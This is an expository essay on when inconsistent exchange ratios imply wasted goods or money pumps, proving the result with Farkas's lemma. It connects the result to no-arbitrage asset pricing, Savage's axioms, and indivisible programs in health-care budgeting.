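# When inconsistent exchange ratios can be exploited: divisibility, fungibility, monotonic preferences and frictionless trade

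## The argument from inconsistent exchange ratios

An exchange ratio is the number of units of one good that an agent gives up, or demands, for one unit of another. The agent can be anything that makes choices, such as a shopper, a firm or a hospital. Someone who gives four apples for an orange trades at a ratio of four to one. If the same person later gives up an orange for two apples, the two ratios are inconsistent, and according to a well-known argument, anyone who trades this way ends up with less than they could have had. The argument interests economists and decision theorists (who study how agents ought to choose) because it rests on so few assumptions. Its conclusion is that an agent who prefers more fruit to less should trade at consistent ratios, whether or not apples are better than oranges.

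*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) aims to explain why theorists describe good decisions, by people or machines, in terms of utility, a number for how much the agent wants each thing. It presents the argument from inconsistent exchange ratios through a story about fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and accepts three offers to trade. Each offer can be written as the net change in apples and oranges, so giving 8 apples for 2 oranges is (−8, +2).

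| Trade | Net change (apples, oranges) | Alice then holds |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | (0, 0) | 8 apples, 1 orange |
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | (−8, +2) | 0 apples, 3 oranges |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | (+2, −1) | 2 apples, 2 oranges |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | (+3, −1) | 5 apples, 1 orange |

The three changes sum to (−3, 0), so Alice ends with three fewer apples and the same number of oranges. An outcome is dominated if another available outcome has more of some good and less of none. Alice's outcome is dominated because she could have kept the three apples by not trading. She is worse off if apples have any positive value to her, however much she likes oranges.

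If an orange is worth *r* apples to her, paying 8 apples for 2 oranges makes sense only when *r* is at least 4. Selling an orange for 2 apples makes sense only when *r* is at most 2, and selling one for 3 apples only when *r* is at most 3. No value of *r* meets all three conditions. In general, an agent's ratios are inconsistent when no supporting prices exist. Supporting prices are positive prices, one for each good, at which every offer the agent accepted is worth at least zero and every offer it refused is worth at most zero.

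Yudkowsky extends the claim to any number of goods. Suppose Alice will swap 4 strawberries for a plum but will not swap 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. Both decisions are consistent with valuing an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 and a strawberry at 0.1. The plum is then worth 0.5 against 0.4 for the 4 strawberries, and the 40 strawberries are worth 4 against 3 for the orange and the apple. Yudkowsky claims that if no list of values accounts for her decisions, some rearrangement of her trades would have given her strictly more of every kind of fruit. His own example shows a weaker result, in which she gains one orange and two strawberries and has the same number of plums and apples. Alice's three trades also fit only the weaker version, since she breaks even on oranges. He concedes in a footnote that the essay contains no proofs, only intuitive arguments that a theorem ought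 to exist, and a proof would need conditions that are not stated in the fruit example.

His other example is Robert, a hospital administrator taken from a psychological experiment on taboo trade-offs. Robert has a budget of $100 million and a long list of ways to spend it. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, a liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves 1, and training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and should save 100. Robert doesn't care about money in itself and counts every life equally. If he saves as many lives as the budget allows, he must act as though a life had one price. He will fund whatever saves lives for less than some figure, say $500,000 each, and turn down whatever costs more per life (leaving aside options too large for his remaining budget). He need not have this figure in mind. If he takes everything under $500,000 a life and refuses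 everything over $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

The argument leaves open whom Robert should save. He might value a 10-year-old's life five times as much as a 70-year-old's, and move $100,000 from a use that saves 8 old people to one that saves 2 children. This saves six fewer people, and a single price per life no longer fits his decisions. But the argument still applies, with the two age groups in place of apples and oranges. Either some relative value of the two groups' lives fits all his decisions, or he could have saved more people in one group without saving fewer in the other.

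### Rearrangements and pumps

Discussions of inconsistent ratios often conflate two claims. The weaker claim is that the agent would have ended up with more goods by choosing differently from the same offers. The stronger claim is that a counterparty can pump the agent, taking goods from it and giving nothing in return through a sequence of trades that the agent accepts at each step.

Robert could lose out through inconsistent exchange ratios without anyone exploiting him. Suppose he pays for the transplant and turns down both the dialysis machine and the nurses' training. No single price per life fits these choices, since he has spent $1 million to save one life and refused to save others at about $33,000 and $100 each. The two options he refused would have saved 103 lives for $110,000, leaving him $890,000 to spend. Yet the supplier of the liver may have charged no more than it cost, and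 no one else gains the 102 additional lives he failed to save. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an agent who wastes time trading in a circle, since no one else gains the lost time.

Most of the writing on money pumps concerns cyclic preferences. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is better. The candidate prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each switch. After three switches, the candidate has the original contract again and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the process.

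This example doesn't meet Gustafsson's own standard for a money-pump argument, which has to show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. A candidate who foresees all three offers would take the first switch and decline the second. Accepting the second would lead to the third, and so back to the full professorship with less money, which the candidate likes less than the assistant professorship already in hand. Gustafsson answers with other sequences of offers that do exploit an agent with foresight, including one in which the agent pays at the start to avoid the outcome its later choices would lead to.

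Safety from money pumps is poor evidence of consistency, whether or not those sequences succeed against everyone with circular preferences. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001) shows that behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions.

Alice is a borderline case. If she trades with three strangers, they gain three apples between them, and perhaps none of them notices. If one person takes the other side of all three trades, that person has pumped her once, but can repeat this only if her ratios persist. Suppose Alice always gives 4 apples for an orange and always accepts 2 apples for one, in any quantity. Someone could trade her 2 oranges for her 8 apples, then trade 4 apples to get the oranges back. Alice would have 4 apples left after this first round, 2 after the second and 1 after the third, approaching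 zero as the rounds continued. She would still have her original orange. But this requires Alice to give as many apples for an orange when she has two left as she did when she had eight. Most people would become less willing to give up their apples well before that.

### Ratios that move with holdings

A person can sensibly trade the same two goods at different ratios depending on how much of each they have. The tenth apple matters less than the first, so someone with many apples and few oranges will give up several apples for an orange, while someone with few apples and many oranges will not. In an example from CORE Econ's textbook unit *Doing the best you can*, Karim finds these combinations of daily free time and spending equally good: 15 hours with €540, 16 with €446, 19 with €282 and 20 with €250. He is therefore willing to give up €94 for a sixteenth hour of free time but only €32 for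 a twentieth. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution, and in the standard picture it falls as the person gets more of the good they are acquiring. Treating it as a price per unit is an approximation, which CORE Econ considers good if the units are small.

Karim loses no money if he trades from 15 hours to 20 and back. Buying the five hours costs him 94 + 70 + 53 + 41 + 32 = €290. He then sells them back one at a time for €32, €41, €53, €70 and €94, which also comes to €290, so the counterparty gains nothing. Someone who saw only two of these trades, an hour bought for €94 and an hour sold for €32, would put him in the same class as Alice. Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant throughout his pumps, and Karim's are constant in the same sense. He ranks the same combinations in the same way from start to finish, and his exchange ratio changes because his holdings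 change.

With hindsight, there is still a better set of trades than the one Karim made. Suppose he buys all five hours and then sells one back for €32. If every offer had been open from the start, he could have skipped both the €94 purchase and the €32 sale, kept the same 19 hours of free time and been €62 richer. He fell short because of the order in which the offers reached him, not because of any flaw in his preferences. So an agent's trades can be improvable in hindsight even when its preferences give a counterparty no way to pump it.

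A shifting ratio could also justify Alice's first two trades. With 8 apples, she may well think an orange is worth 4 of them, and with 3 oranges and no apples, she may be glad to get 2 apples for an orange. The third trade is harder to defend because it leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. If each trade improved her position under one steady ranking, that ranking must place 5 apples and 1 orange above the 8 apples and 1 orange she started with, which is impossible for someone who prefers more apples to fewer.

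Even the first two trades look worse if Alice could have taken half of the first offer. She had 2 apples and 2 oranges after the second trade, but giving just 4 apples for 1 orange in the first would have left her with 4 apples and 2 oranges. If she had to trade 8 apples for 2 oranges or not trade at all, that better outcome was not available to her.

### The four conditions

Divisibility, the first of four conditions that are easy to overlook when the goods are fruit, means that an agent can trade any fraction of a good or of an offer. Money comes close to meeting this condition, but cattle, which people have at times used as money, do not. Federal Reserve Education, a teaching site of the US central bank, points out that you can change a $20 bill into a ten, a five, four ones and four quarters, but you can't break down a cow in a similar way.

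Fungibility means that units of a good are interchangeable, whatever their source, label or history. Robert's case relies on this, because a dollar from any part of his budget could buy the same things if he moved it to another part. Cows are not fungible either, since they differ in size and shape and some are worth more than others.

Monotonicity means that the agent always prefers more of any good, provided it has no less of the others. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who would like to eat less sugar and cannot taste the difference between one lump and two. This person would rather not have a second lump, even for free, which violates monotonicity.

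The last condition is frictionless trade. Friction is anything that prevents a trade or makes a trader give up more than the goods handed over. Barter involves a lot of friction. In an example from Federal Reserve Education, a bassoonist with a broken car would have to find, before nine the next morning, a mechanic willing to repair it in exchange for a private bassoon concert.

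## The theorem when every condition holds

If all four conditions hold, the argument about Alice's fruit is a theorem with a fairly short proof. It applies to any agent that faces a finite list of offers, accepts some and refuses the rest.

Each offer is a vector that lists the net change in each good. Vectors are added one good at a time, so (−8, +2) plus (+2, −1) is (−6, +1). In hindsight, the agent could have skipped a trade it made, which adds the vector with every sign reversed, or accepted a trade it refused, which adds the vector unchanged. Undoing a trade here means never having made it, so the other party does not have to agree to take the goods back.

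Suppose Alice gave 8 apples for 2 oranges and refused a separate offer of 1 orange for 3 apples. Undoing her trade would change her apples and oranges by (+8, −2), and taking the refused offer twice would change them by (−6, +2), for a net gain of 2 apples. The refused offer was available only once, but she could take it once and undo half of her trade. She would then gain 1 apple and have the same number of oranges.

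Call a change a pure gain if it contains more of some good and less of none. For any finite list of decisions, exactly one of these statements is true:

- There are supporting prices for those decisions.
- Some non-negative multiples of the accepted offers (undone) and the refused offers (added) sum to a pure gain.

If we divide all the multiples by the largest, each is at most 1 and the result is still a pure gain. So the agent never needs to undo more of a trade than it made, or take more of an offer than it received. The rearrangement also can't leave the agent owing goods, because the agent ends with at least as much of everything as it actually had.

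The theorem applies to decisions regardless of the preferences behind them, so it covers Karim's trades in free time even though his preferences were consistent. Economists use a different result, Afriat's theorem, to test whether any stable ranking could explain a shopper's choices.

### Alice's three trades

Let *a* be the price of an apple and *o* the price of an orange. If each of Alice's three trades is worth at least zero, then −8*a* + 2*o* ≥ 0, 2*a* − *o* ≥ 0 and 3*a* − *o* ≥ 0. Adding the three conditions gives −3*a* ≥ 0, which is impossible if apples have a positive price.

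The 3 in this impossible condition is the number of apples she lost. The same multiples, one of each trade, reveal the contradiction in her prices and recover her fruit. Border (2020) attributes a similar reading to Kuhn in *Inequalities and alternatives*, lecture notes on the mathematics behind such theorems. In that reading, if a system of linear equations has no solution, the equations can be weighted and combined into an obvious falsehood, such as zero being greater than zero.

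Undoing all three trades returns 3 apples and no oranges. If Alice can also undo part of a trade, she has more choice about which fruit to recover.

| Share of 8-for-2 trade undone | Share of both orange sales undone | Net change (apples, oranges) | Alice then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | (0, 0) | 5 apples, 1 orange |
| All | All | (+3, 0) | 8 apples, 1 orange |
| 3/4 | All | (+1, +0.5) | 6 apples, 1.5 oranges |
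| 5/8 | All | (0, +0.75) | 5 apples, 1.75 oranges |

With 6 apples and 1.5 oranges, she would have more of both fruits than she ended up with. No selection of whole trades would have achieved this. Yudkowsky claimed this stronger result for every inconsistent trader, but it can fail when a price is zero.

### The proof

The two statements can't both be true. Suppose a list of decisions had both supporting prices and a rearrangement that yields a pure gain. At those prices, every accepted offer is worth at least zero and every refused offer at most zero. The rearrangement undoes accepted offers and adds refused ones, in non-negative multiples, so it is worth at most zero. But a pure gain contains more of some good and less of none, so at positive prices it is worth more than zero, which is a contradiction.

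It is harder to show that prices exist whenever no rearrangement yields a pure gain. With two goods, a graph can show the possible changes, with apples on the horizontal axis and oranges on the vertical axis. The changes the agent can reach using non-negative multiples form a cone, which in two dimensions is usually a wedge with its tip at the origin. Pure gains are in the upper right quarter of the graph (the positive orthant, if there are more than two goods). If the cone contains no pure gain, a straight line through the origin should separate the cone from the pure gains.

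The slope of that line is an exchange ratio. If an agent gives 8 apples for 2 oranges but refuses to give 5 apples for 1 orange, the line can have any slope at which an orange is worth between 4 and 5 apples. With three goods the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. The separating hyperplane theorem, which Nau (2025) calls "where the numbers come from" in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, lets us derive prices from a list of trades that contains only quantities of goods.

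The proof uses Farkas's lemma to show that a separating line exists, which the picture only illustrates. Gyula Farkas proved a version of the lemma in 1902. By the lemma, given a finite list of vectors and a target vector *b*, either *b* is a sum of non-negative multiples of the listed vectors, or there are prices at which every listed vector is worth at most zero and *b* is worth more than zero.

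Suppose *b* is outside the cone that the listed vectors generate. A cone generated by finitely many vectors includes its own edges, so it has a point *c* that is nearest to *b*. Let *p* = *b* − *c*, and write *p* · *z* for the value of a vector *z* at prices *p*, which is each quantity times its price, added up. These prices have the required properties:

1. *p* · *c* = 0. The whole ray from the origin through *c* is in the cone, and the nearest point on a ray is where the line from *b* meets it at a right angle. (If *c* is the origin, the value is zero anyway.)
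2. *p* · *b* > 0. Since *b* = *p* + *c*, its value is *p* · *p* + *p* · *c* = *p* · *p*, which is positive because *b* and *c* are different points.
3. *p* · *z* ≤ 0 for every *z* in the cone. For any positive number *t*, the point *c* + *tz* is also in the cone, so it is no nearer to *b* than *c* is. Comparing the squared distances gives *p* · *z* ≤ (*t*/2)(*z* · *z*). This holds however small *t* is, so *p* · *z* can't be positive.

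The prices from Farkas's lemma might include zeros or negative numbers, so the proof applies the lemma once for each good. For apples, the target is one extra apple and nothing else. The proof also adds to the cone the option of throwing away any amount of any good. If the target were in this larger cone, some rearrangement would give Alice an extra apple plus whatever she threw away, which would be a pure gain. By assumption no pure gain is possible, so the target is outside the cone, and Farkas's lemma supplies prices.

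At these prices an apple is worth more than zero, and every undone acceptance and added refusal is worth at most zero. Throwing a good away is also worth at most zero, so no price is negative. Oranges might have a price of zero, but repeating the argument with one extra orange as the target gives a second set of prices in which oranges have a positive price. Adding the two sets makes both prices positive, and every undone acceptance and added refusal is still worth at most zero. The summed prices are the supporting prices, and the same steps work for any number of goods.

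Border uses this good-by-good method for Stiemke's 1915 theorem, which allows negative as well as positive multiples. Stiemke's theorem and the one about Alice are both special cases of a result in Motzkin's 1934 doctoral thesis. Border also gives a version of Motzkin's theorem for rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions). It implies that if every offer involves rational quantities, whole-number multiples are enough to reach a pure gain, so an agent who could repeat each offer as often as it liked would not need to divide any of them.

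### Where the conditions enter

Alice can recover her 3 apples by undoing whole trades, but other rearrangements require divisibility because they use half or three-quarters of a trade. An all-or-nothing offer doesn't allow that.

The proof assumes fungibility whenever it adds vectors. The +8 apples from undoing one trade and the −3 from undoing another add up to +5 only if the apples are interchangeable. Border (1984), in *Elementary Asset Pricing Theory*, requires the same of financial assets. A dollar from one asset must be a perfect substitute for a dollar from another, which he says would not be true if some assets paid in van Gogh paintings and others in Malibu beach houses.

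The algebra shows, without using the agent's preferences, that a different selection of trades would have produced more of some good and less of none. Monotonicity makes that outcome an improvement for the agent. If Alice has nowhere to put three more apples, the theorem is still true of her trades, but she has no reason to regret them.

The vectors fully describe the offers only if trade is frictionless. If an offer of an orange for 3 apples also requires an hour's drive, the vector (−3, +1) makes the offer look better than it is. Alice might reasonably refuse it because of the drive, which the vector omits.

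Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem shows only that an improving rearrangement exists, not that a counterparty can exploit Alice. Refusing to give 3 apples for an orange doesn't commit her to giving an orange for 3 apples, since she might want a gap between her buying and selling prices. If she would accept the reverse of every trade she refuses, in any fractional amount and whatever she holds at the time, then a counterparty can offer her the reverse of the improving rearrangement and take the goods she loses.

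Nau works with trades that the agent is willing to accept, so in his version, if no prices fit them, the agent can always be pumped. He lists the trades as rows of a matrix and uses a computer tool, such as Excel's Solver, to find either values that make every row worth at least zero or a weighted sum of rows that is a sure loss. His principle for handling money, "don't throw it away or allow your pocket to be picked", covers both rearrangements and pumps.

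### The no-arbitrage theorem of finance

The same mathematics applies to bets. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* discusses what is wrong with giving a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Suppose someone with these beliefs pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads, and 70 cents for one worth $1 if it lands tails. The two goods are now money if the coin lands heads and money if it lands tails. Ignoring interest, the buyer's net gain in dollars is (+0.40, −0.60) from the heads ticket and (−0.70, +0.30) from the tails ticket. The total is (−0.30, −0.30), so the buyer loses 30 cents however the coin lands.

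As with Alice, no supporting prices exist. The heads ticket is worth buying only if a dollar received on heads is worth at least 1.5 dollars received on tails, and the tails ticket only if that dollar is worth at most about 0.43 dollars received on tails. If the tickets cost 60 cents and 40 cents, prices of 0.6 and 0.4 would support both purchases. Supporting prices for money in different outcomes behave like probabilities when scaled to sum to 1.

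Border's notes on asset pricing state the general version. There are finitely many possible states of the world tomorrow. Each asset has a price today and pays a certain amount in each state, so we can represent buying one unit as a vector with the price as a negative entry, followed by the payoffs. An investor can also hold a negative quantity of an asset by selling it short, which means taking money now in return for making the payoffs later. Border calls a combination of assets an arbitrage portfolio if it is a pure gain. Either an arbitrage portfolio exists or there are positive prices today for a dollar in each state such that every asset costs exactly what its payoffs are worth at those prices, but not both.

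This is the theorem about Alice with each asset entered twice, as a purchase and as a sale at the same price. If an investor has made neither trade, both count as refused, so each must be worth at most zero. Since one is the reverse of the other, both are worth exactly zero, which gives the pricing formula. In *Two Versions of the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Berti, Pratelli and Rigo start from one-sided offers and get an inequality, which becomes an equality when every offer has a reverse. Robert's budget can also produce an equality. If he funds part of a program that he could have expanded, he has accepted one part and refused the rest, so the program's cost per life must equal his price per life.

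Supporting prices may not be unique, as with Robert's price per life. Border shows that the state prices are unique if combinations of the assets can reproduce any pattern of payoffs across the states. Otherwise, the absence of arbitrage leaves a range of possible prices, and narrowing it requires information about investors' preferences.

Nau explains that, for each investor, a state price combines how likely the investor thinks the state is with how much an extra dollar would matter in it, so it isn't a forecast. A homeowner may pay more for fire insurance than its expected payout, because the money would be most useful after a fire. The theorem shows that the price of a dollar in each state must be consistent across trades, but it doesn't show how much of that price comes from the investor's beliefs and how much from the need for money in that state.

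Dybvig and Ross (2003), in *Arbitrage, state prices and portfolio theory*, add a third equivalent condition, that some agent who prefers more to less has an optimal choice in the market. If a free profit were available, such an agent would always want more of it and never settle on a portfolio. Conversely, if a market has no arbitrage, at least one conceivable investor with monotonic preferences would have an optimal choice in it.

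Probability theorists had versions of this result before financial economists did. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions* (2023) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti, who called betting prices coherent if nobody could combine the bets into a sure loss for the person offering them. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, a survey of the theorem's history, also credits Shimony and Kemeny. They showed that, with finitely many states, a set of bets allows no riskless profit exactly when some probability distribution prices all of them. Harrison and Pliska proved the corresponding theorem for asset markets around 1980.

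Buehler (1976), in *Coherent Preferences*, applied the idea to preferences in general. He called a set of preferences incoherent if reversing some of them would increase utility uniformly, and used separating hyperplanes to show that coherent preferences could have come from a probability measure. Reversing preferences is similar to undoing some of Alice's trades and adding others, but Buehler required a gain everywhere, whereas a pure gain can be three apples and no oranges.

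In *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, Nau and McCardle (1991) called no-arbitrage the fundamental principle of economic rationality in decisions, games and markets, but only where money is available for measurement and exchange. Those settings come close to meeting the conditions of divisibility, fungibility and monotonic preferences.

### Why every price must be positive

A proof of the no-arbitrage theorem has to rule out negative prices, which counting equations and unknowns doesn't do. Finding prices means solving one equation for each asset, with one unknown for each state. A system with at least as many unknowns as equations usually has a solution, but some of the prices in it may be negative. Suppose the only offer open to Alice is an apple and an orange for nothing, or (+1, +1). Prices of 1 for an apple and −1 for an orange give this offer a value of zero, so they solve the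 equation even though she could simply take the fruit. In the proof above, the option of throwing goods away rules out negative prices.

The problem with zero prices is harder to spot. Suppose Alice also owns a plum, which none of her three trades involves, and the plum has a price of 1 while apples and oranges have a price of zero. All three trades are then worth zero, so they count as optimal even though she lost three apples for nothing. Requiring every price to be positive rules this out.

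The plum also shows where Yudkowsky's stronger claim fails. Alice can rearrange her trades to get more apples and more oranges, but not another plum. A theorem in Border, which Dantzig attributed to Jean Ville, gives the exact condition for a gain in every good. Such a gain is available only if no set of prices supports the agent's decisions, even when some prices (but not all) can be zero. If the only prices that support the decisions include a zero, the agent has wasted something but can't necessarily get more of everything.

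Early work on the asset-pricing theorem had the same gap. Stephen Ross gave the first precise version by separating the available trades from the interior of the positive orthant, where every entry is positive. According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, this method could not guarantee a positive price in every state, even with finitely many states. A separating line can run along an axis without entering the interior, and the good on that axis then has a price of zero. Harrison and Pliska needed an extra argument to guarantee positive prices. *No Arbitrage*, an essay on the economist David Kreps's work, calls this step fairly straightforward in the finite case but not trivial.

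In betting, a zero price on an outcome means that the bettor treats it as impossible. Nau defines an ex-post arbitrage in a given state as an acceptable bet that loses money in that state and never makes money in any other. A bettor can rule this out only by giving the state a positive probability. Someone who is certain that it won't rain might accept a bet that loses $100 if it rains and pays nothing if it doesn't, because the bet is worth zero at that person's own prices.

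Border points out that the finance theorem assumes investors agree that every state is possible. Suppose you are sure that state 2 will never occur, and I am sure that state 1 won't. I could borrow from you on the condition that I repay only in state 1, and spend the money on an asset that pays only in state 2. I would think I had found an arbitrage, while you would think you had made a safe loan and I had wasted the money. This involves monotonicity because you have no reason to want more money in a state you consider impossible.

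#### Infinitely many offers or outcomes

The theorem can fail if the list of offers is infinite. Suppose an agent refuses to give half an orange for an apple, and also refuses to give a third of an orange, a quarter, and so on. Any positive price for apples would make one of these refusals a mistake, since an apple would eventually be worth more than the fraction of an orange requested for it. So there are no supporting prices. But every finite rearrangement leaves the agent with less orange, so there is no pure gain either. The agent may value any amount of orange, however small, above any number of apples. The cone doesn't include all of its edges, because the offers approach a free apple without reaching one.

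Kreps dealt with this in financial markets by ruling out free lunches, which are gains that investors can approach as closely as they like, even if they never reach them. His definition also lets investors throw money away. The finite proof used this assumption only to keep prices from going negative, but *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* reports that it can't be dropped in Kreps's setting.

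Prices can again be zero when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a 2026 post by Li, concerns Leonard Savage's 1954 theory. In this theory, an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Savage's axioms about preferences between acts imply that the agent maximizes expected utility, the average of the utilities in each state weighted by the agent's probabilities. They also require infinitely many states, each with probability zero.

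Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one act gives 1 more unit of utility than another in state 1, half a unit more in state 2, a third more in state 3, and so on. The first thousand states have a combined probability of zero, and in all the others the improvement is less than a thousandth of a unit. The same reasoning works for the first million states, or any other number, so the expected improvement is smaller than every positive amount and must be zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two acts, even though the first is better in every state.

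According to the post, Yudkowsky argues that coherence protects an agent from dominated choices. His argument about fruit mostly goes the other way, from avoiding waste to having consistent prices. The finite theorem covers both directions, because positive prices exclude a pure gain. Li's result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that expected utility alone may not rule out dominated choices when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a conference paper on the same result, traces the problem to an event that matters to the agent but divides into infinitely many pieces, each with probability zero.

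The usual remedy is countable additivity, which requires the probability of an infinite sequence of separate events to be the sum of their probabilities. A numbered list of states with zero probability each would then have a total probability of zero, so it couldn't include every state. When a commenter on the post raised this, Li agreed that the result does not apply under countable additivity. However, some acts then no longer have an expected utility, whereas Savage wanted his theory to cover every act. Since most applied work already assumes countable additivity, the result mainly affects people who appeal to Savage's axioms in their original form.

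In the post, Li says that the failure is not a money pump and that any exploitation would depend on further assumptions about trade. Elsewhere, Li claims that there is a simple Dutch book against such an agent. The disagreement may depend on what an indifferent agent does. It might trade the better act for the worse one if asked, but its preferences don't require it to.

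## Indivisible goods and all-or-nothing offers

Many trades can't be split. A seller may sell oranges only by the crate, and a hospital can't perform half of a liver transplant. Indivisibility affects only one direction of the theorem. Supporting prices still rule out a pure gain, but when no such prices exist, the rearrangement that improves on the agent's choices may use half of one offer and a third of another. An agent that must take each offer whole can't carry out such a rearrangement, so its inconsistent ratios don't prove that it wasted anything.

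Alice is in this situation if she stops after her first two trades, with two of each fruit. Her ratios are already inconsistent, but no other outcome she could have reached with whole trades has more of one fruit and at least as much of the other.

| Trades made | Alice then holds | √apples + 4.3√oranges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 apples, 1 orange | 7.13 |
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 apples, 3 oranges | 7.45 |
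| Both trades | 2 apples, 2 oranges | 7.50 |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 10 apples, 0 oranges | 3.16 |
| Half of the 8-for-2 trade | 4 apples, 2 oranges | 8.08 |

The last column shows a utility function that would lead Alice to make these choices. Because it uses square roots, each additional piece of fruit adds less utility than the one before. Each trade raises her utility, and she would make both even if she knew about both offers in advance. Any weight on oranges between about 3.87 and 4.44 would give the same result as 4.3. So Alice can have stable preferences, always want more fruit, choose the best outcome available, and still trade at inconsistent ratios.

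Alice's ratios conflict because the 8-for-2 trade was too big. Under this utility function, when she has 8 apples and 1 orange, she would trade up to about 12 apples per orange for a small piece of orange. When she has two of each fruit, she would trade only up to 4.3. If she could accept part of the 8-for-2 offer, she would take about 73% of it, leaving her with about 2.1 apples and 2.5 oranges. She would then refuse to sell an orange for 2 apples. Because she must take all of the offer or none, she runs out of apples and buys some back at a worse rate.

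One more whole offer can change the conclusion. Suppose the stranger who pays 3 apples for an orange now arrives. Alice refuses, because having 5 apples and 1 orange would reduce her utility to 6.54. But she would have done better to wait and sell the stranger the orange she has already sold for 2 apples. She would then have 3 apples and 2 oranges, which is more apples and the same number of oranges as she has now, using only whole trades.

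### A budget with large options

Suppose Robert has $1 million and three options. Option A costs $600,000 and saves 9 lives, while B and C cost $500,000 each and save 7 lives each. A is the best value, at about $67,000 per life compared with $71,000 for the others. But if Robert funds A, he has only $400,000 left, which isn't enough for B or C. His best plan is to fund B and C and save 14 lives.

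No single price per life fits this plan. Accepting B and C makes sense only if he values a life at $71,429 or more, and refusing A only if he values it at $66,667 or less. If he could fund part of an option, his choices would be wasteful, because he could save 14.6 lives on average by funding A and spending the remaining $400,000 on 0.8 of B.

Yudkowsky anticipates part of this problem in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He considers an option that would save 100,000 lives for $200 million, twice Robert's budget. He concedes that Robert can be expected to take every option below his cutoff price only if the options are "small enough or granular enough". Option A uses 60% of the budget, so it is presumably too large to meet this condition.

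Yudkowsky concedes too little in his other caveat. In his example, Robert has $4 million left after taking his other best opportunities. He can't afford to save 15 lives for $5 million, so he saves 8 lives for $4 million instead. Yudkowsky maintains that Robert is still buying the best options he can afford, as an agent with a consistent price per life would. But with options A, B and C, an agent that bought the best-value option first would choose A and save 9 lives instead of 14.

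Even with Yudkowsky's own numbers, Robert should check whether he can free another $1 million by dropping something he has already chosen. The $5 million option saves 7 more lives than the $4 million one, so the swap is worthwhile if the dropped spending would have saved fewer than 7 lives, which means it cost more than about $143,000 per life. At Yudkowsky's cutoff of $500,000 per life, $1 million saves only 2 lives.

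### Critical ratios in health care

Health economists have argued about the same problem, because a standard way to choose treatments is to rank them by cost per unit of health. The method goes back to *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973), which considers a government agency that wants the most benefit from a fixed budget. The agency ranks its projects by benefit per unit of cost and funds them from the top until the money runs out. The ratio at which it stops, called the critical ratio, is also the extra benefit that one more unit of money would bring.

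In their example, the agency has a budget of 70 and five possible projects, listed here from best to worst value.

| Project | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |

The agency funds projects 4 and 3, then spends the remaining 20 on two-thirds of project 2, for a total benefit of 180 and a critical ratio of 2. Weinstein and Zeckhauser get this result by assuming that every project is completely divisible. If the agency had to fund whole projects, its maximum benefit would be 160. It could reach this by funding projects 2 and 3 and leaving out project 4, the best value on the list. It could also fund projects 1, 3 and 4 and leave out project 2, which is twice as good value as project 1. Neither plan fits any critical ratio, so an agency that did as well as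 possible with whole projects would look inconsistent.

Stephen Birch and Amiram Gafni criticized the use of such rules in health care in *Cost effectiveness/utility analyses* (1992). They objected, among other things, that ratio rules give wrong answers if programs are indivisible, and argued that planners should compare whole combinations of programs instead. Defenders of the rules, including Weinstein, accepted this point as valid but well known, and attributed most of the other objections to misuse of the ratios. Birch and Gafni replied in *Changing the problem to fit the solution* (1993) that real health care projects are not completely divisible and don't have constant returns to scale.

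Constant returns to scale means that a fraction of the cost buys the same fraction of the benefit. The theorem about Alice's fruit assumes this too, since half of an offer means half of every entry in its vector. Suppose Robert can spend $400,000 on option B, but some of the money goes on premises that he would need at any scale. If he saves 5 lives with it instead of 5.6, then A and part of B together save 14 lives, no more than B and C, so he gains nothing by dividing his spending on B. Elbasha and Messonnier (2004), in *Cost‐effectiveness analysis and health care resource allocation*, argue that health programs often violate constant returns, and that ratio rules are then no longer optimal.

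A method based on replacement avoids both assumptions. In *Health Economic Assessment*, Simoens (2010) describes a health care payer who looks for an existing medicine whose cancellation would free enough money for a new one, and switches if patients gain more health than they lose. Every switch is an improvement, but Simoens points out that the payer may not reach the best overall plan. Robert could get stuck this way. If he has funded A, he has to cancel it to add B, which would lose 9 lives to save 7. The same is true of C. He finds the better plan only if he considers B and C together.

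#### The cost of funding only whole programs

*Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* (Dakin and Tsiachristas, 2024) compares several ways of allocating a partly hypothetical health budget of £1.4 billion, along with 128,000 hours of operating theatre time, among 23 programs. It measures health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year of life for less if the person is in poor health. The best combination of whole programs produced 739,332 QALYs. If the health service could fund parts of programs, the best plan produced 742,329, about 0.4% more.

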